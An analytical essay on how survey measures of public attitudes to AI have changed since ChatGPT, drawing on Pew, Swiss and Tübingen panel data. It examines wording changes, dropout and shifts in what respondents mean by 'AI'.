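Pew has asked Americans the same few questions about AI for several years. The figures for concern come from Pew Research Center (2026).

| Survey | Heard or read a lot about AI | Interact with AI several times a day or more | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 28% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | – | 52% |
| February 2024 | – | 22% | – |
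| August 2024 | 40% | 27% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 31% | 50% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 36% | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | 52% |

The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by about seven points a year until 2025, then by only one. This slowdown may not mean that awareness has levelled off, because Pew changed the question in 2026. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), respondents first read that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with recognising speech or pictures as examples. In the Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire, respondents are asked how much they have heard or read about artificial intelligence without first reading a description of it.

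The figures from 2022 to 2025 are comparable because all of them came with the preamble, but the 2026 figure isn't comparable with them because the preamble was dropped. The preamble's examples, recognising speech and pictures, may make a respondent think of her phone's voice assistant and the camera that finds faces, neither of which is much in the news. Without the preamble, she may think of ChatGPT, which she hears about every day. In that case, dropping the preamble raised the 2026 figure, and awareness may even have fallen. Or the examples may have reminded people of things they had heard about, in which case dropping them lowered the figure and hid a further rise. A change of one point is also small enough to be chance.

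Pew already randomly assigns respondents to one of two versions of the questionnaire, so it could have left the preamble out of one version to measure its effect.

Reported chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but the 2024 question asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, while the 2026 question asked whether they *ever use* one. The older wording also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so actual use probably grew by more than 16 percentage points.

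The column on interacting with AI may reflect a change in what people mean by "AI". The share who said they interacted with AI several times a day or more fell from 28% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024. Actual contact with AI is unlikely to have fallen, because companies were adding it to more products. More likely, ChatGPT led people to use the word more narrowly. Someone who counted her spam filter and film recommendations in 2022 may have counted only chatbots in 2024. However, the 2022 survey also included the quiz about AI in everyday products, which could have raised that year's figure if people took the quiz first.

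According to Pew Research Center, 40% of respondents had heard a lot about AI in August 2024, but only 28% had heard a lot about chatbots. By February 2026, the figures were 48% and 44%. The narrower gap may mean that "AI" and "chatbots" were becoming nearly the same topic for many people, though the change in wording affects this comparison too.

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release and has hardly changed since. Over much of the same period, the metaphors people used for AI became warmer. Someone can find a chatbot friendly and still worry about what AI will do to jobs, so a single trend line for "attitudes to AI" would be misleading.

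### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

The Swiss survey in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* tried to keep the meaning of "AI" fixed. The researchers questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT, and a different 1,488 people in July and August 2023. They weighted both samples to match the Swiss population by age, gender, language region, education and political orientation. Participants judged how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision:

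- detecting fake news
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- making a medical diagnosis
- choosing job applicants to interview
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner.

| Average across the seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| An AI decision is definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
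| Humans and AI should work together | 72.1% | 66.7% |

Opposition rose from 47% to 52% if we include people who found AI decisions "rather" unacceptable. Average acceptance fell significantly for most of the decisions, though the paper gives the number of decisions with a significant fall as four in one place and five in another.

The researchers also report that gaps between groups widened. University graduates' views stayed about the same, while less educated people became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. The gender comparison is weak evidence of a growing gap, because one of two nearly equal falls can be statistically significant while the other just misses the threshold. When all seven decisions were combined, gender made no significant difference in either year.

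Before answering, all respondents read the same primer, which defined AI as "computer software that learns from data" and can make decisions or predictions. Its examples were voice assistants, self-driving cars, Amazon's recommendations, robots, content moderation and facial recognition. It also told people not to think of machines that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films or HAL 9000 from *2001*.

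Since the primer was the same in both years, it should have limited any change in what people pictured. But the researchers say they can't be certain it gave everyone an equivalent mental model, and they suggest that the fall in acceptance may partly reflect a changing idea of what AI is. For example, a man might read in both years that an AI system will decide on his loan. In 2022, he imagines a formula that adds up his income and debts. In 2023, he imagines ChatGPT, which he knows makes things up, reading his application. He could object to the second system without having changed his opinion of the first. The primer wouldn't prevent this, because a chatbot is also software that learns from data.

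Mentioning Skynet may also have brought it to mind for people who hadn't been thinking of it, and the researchers acknowledge that calling such systems "unrealistic" may have discouraged people from expressing fears about advanced AI. But both effects would have been present in both years, so they are more likely to have distorted the levels in each year than the change between years.

Even if every respondent pictured the same system, the surveys couldn't show that ChatGPT caused the fall, because they were seventeen months apart and had no comparison group unexposed to ChatGPT. By 2023, 45% of respondents had tried it and 96% had heard of it. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI had tripled, and the researchers think that stories about invented answers and bias made people more sceptical. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* links news coverage of ChatGPT to repeated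 surveys that began shortly after its launch, a design that could test this explanation.

### Following the same people

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed the same Americans six times, at two-month intervals, from September 2024 to July 2025. The participants already used language-based AI or were open to using it. Two of the questionnaires, *AI Trends_Wave3* and *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, defined "AI" as language-based systems like ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, as well as Siri and Alexa. Users then named their favourite system and said whether it seemed more like a tool or more like a social actor, "some form of social being you can interact with".

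Luther and Sarigül report in *From Tools to Companions?* that, over six surveys, people increasingly saw AI as a tool. The researchers had expected more and more people to choose "social actor" instead. People's intention to use AI started high and declined, whichever way they saw it. At any given time, those who saw AI as a social actor rated the system as more intelligent, but they didn't come to feel closer to it than the others did.

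Because the same people answered repeatedly, these surveys are better evidence of revised beliefs than the metaphors or the Swiss survey. But about half of the participants dropped out. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports 1,007 participants in the first survey and 514 in the last. The share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%, but the number of users fell from about 766 to 459, and the number of non-users fell from about 241 to 55. Some of the non-users must have started using AI or left the study, and the totals don't show how many did each. If people who saw AI as a social actor were more likely to leave, the share choosing "tool" would have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

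One way to keep the group the same is to analyse only people who answered every time, as Zhang (2026) did with 524 Chinese students over 18 months in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*. However, people who complete such a study may be more interested in AI than those who drop out.

The question in the Tübingen study could also change meaning from one survey to the next, because each survey asked about the person's *current* favourite. Someone who named Alexa in September and ChatGPT in March was judging two different products. Answering the same question six times may have changed people's answers, much as Kempton's questions changed Bill's idea of his thermostat.

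Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or social actor?*, used four of the study's surveys to examine how credible people found their AI system. Comparing different people at one time, they found that those who saw the system as a social actor tended to enjoy it more and think it more intelligent, which in turn was linked to finding it more credible. They found no support for this chain in how individuals changed from one survey to the next. So even if people who call AI a friend trust it more than people who call it a computer, we can't assume that someone who switches from "computer" to "friend" will begin to trust it more.

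Shorter studies have followed people as they used one chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found the chatbot more competent and useful with each session, and felt closer to it. They also told it more about themselves, though the researchers say they can't tell whether closeness caused this. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared five days of friendly chats with keeping a journal. After the chats, people rated technology as much more empathetic (67.8 against 51.6 on average), but their trust in chatbots was about the same (3.30 against 3.25).

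### More human-like or more of a tool?

Americans' metaphors for AI became more human-like in 2023 and 2024, while the Tübingen participants came to see AI more as a tool in 2024 and 2025. Opinion may have reversed between the two studies. But both findings could be true even of the same period, for two reasons.

First, the two measures may classify the same belief differently. "AI is like an assistant" usually counts as a human-like metaphor, but someone who thinks of ChatGPT as an assistant because it gets his letters written may well tick "tool", which the questionnaire describes as something "you use to get things done".

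The other reason is that newcomers can move the average one way while experienced users move it the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of non-users see AI as a social being, as do 40% of people in their first year with a chatbot and 30% of longer-term users. If 20% of adults have just started using chatbots and the rest have never used one, 16% of all adults see AI as a social being. A year later, another 30% of adults have started, and the overall figure is 23%. It has risen by seven points, although it has fallen by ten among the original users. Researchers who follow only those users will report that people are coming to see AI less as a social being, while researchers who sample the whole population will report the opposite.

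The novelty of AI may be wearing off. Researchers at the University of South Carolina, who run a repeated national survey, describe generative AI as part of everyday routine and no longer mainly an experiment. But the numbers in the example are made up, and nobody has compared new and experienced users' metaphors over time.

### Telling the three changes apart

The studies differ in which of the three changes they can detect or rule out.

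| Study | Can it show individuals revising a belief? | Could a changing population explain the trend? | Could a changing meaning of "AI" explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | No, different people each month | Yes, more people had used chatbots | Yes, no definition |
| Pew Research Center | No, only totals | Yes, more people had used chatbots | Yes, especially after the preamble went |
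| *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* | No, different people each time | Partly, many had tried ChatGPT by 2023 | Less easily, because of the primer |
| Luther and Sarigül | Yes | Partly, through dropout | Partly, because favourites can change |
| *Tailored to you* | Yes | Only through dropout | No, people judged one chatbot |

A study could separate three reasons why the public's answers about AI change by following one group of people over time and also surveying a new sample each year. Everyone would answer the same question twice, once about "AI" and once about a chatbot described in the same words every time. If the first group's answers about the chatbot change, those people have revised a belief. If their answers stay the same but the new samples' answers change, the population has changed. If answers about the chatbot stay the same in both the group and the samples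 while answers about "AI" change, the word has probably come to mean something else.

Pew's question about the first type of AI that comes to mind could confirm this once Pew has asked it more than once.
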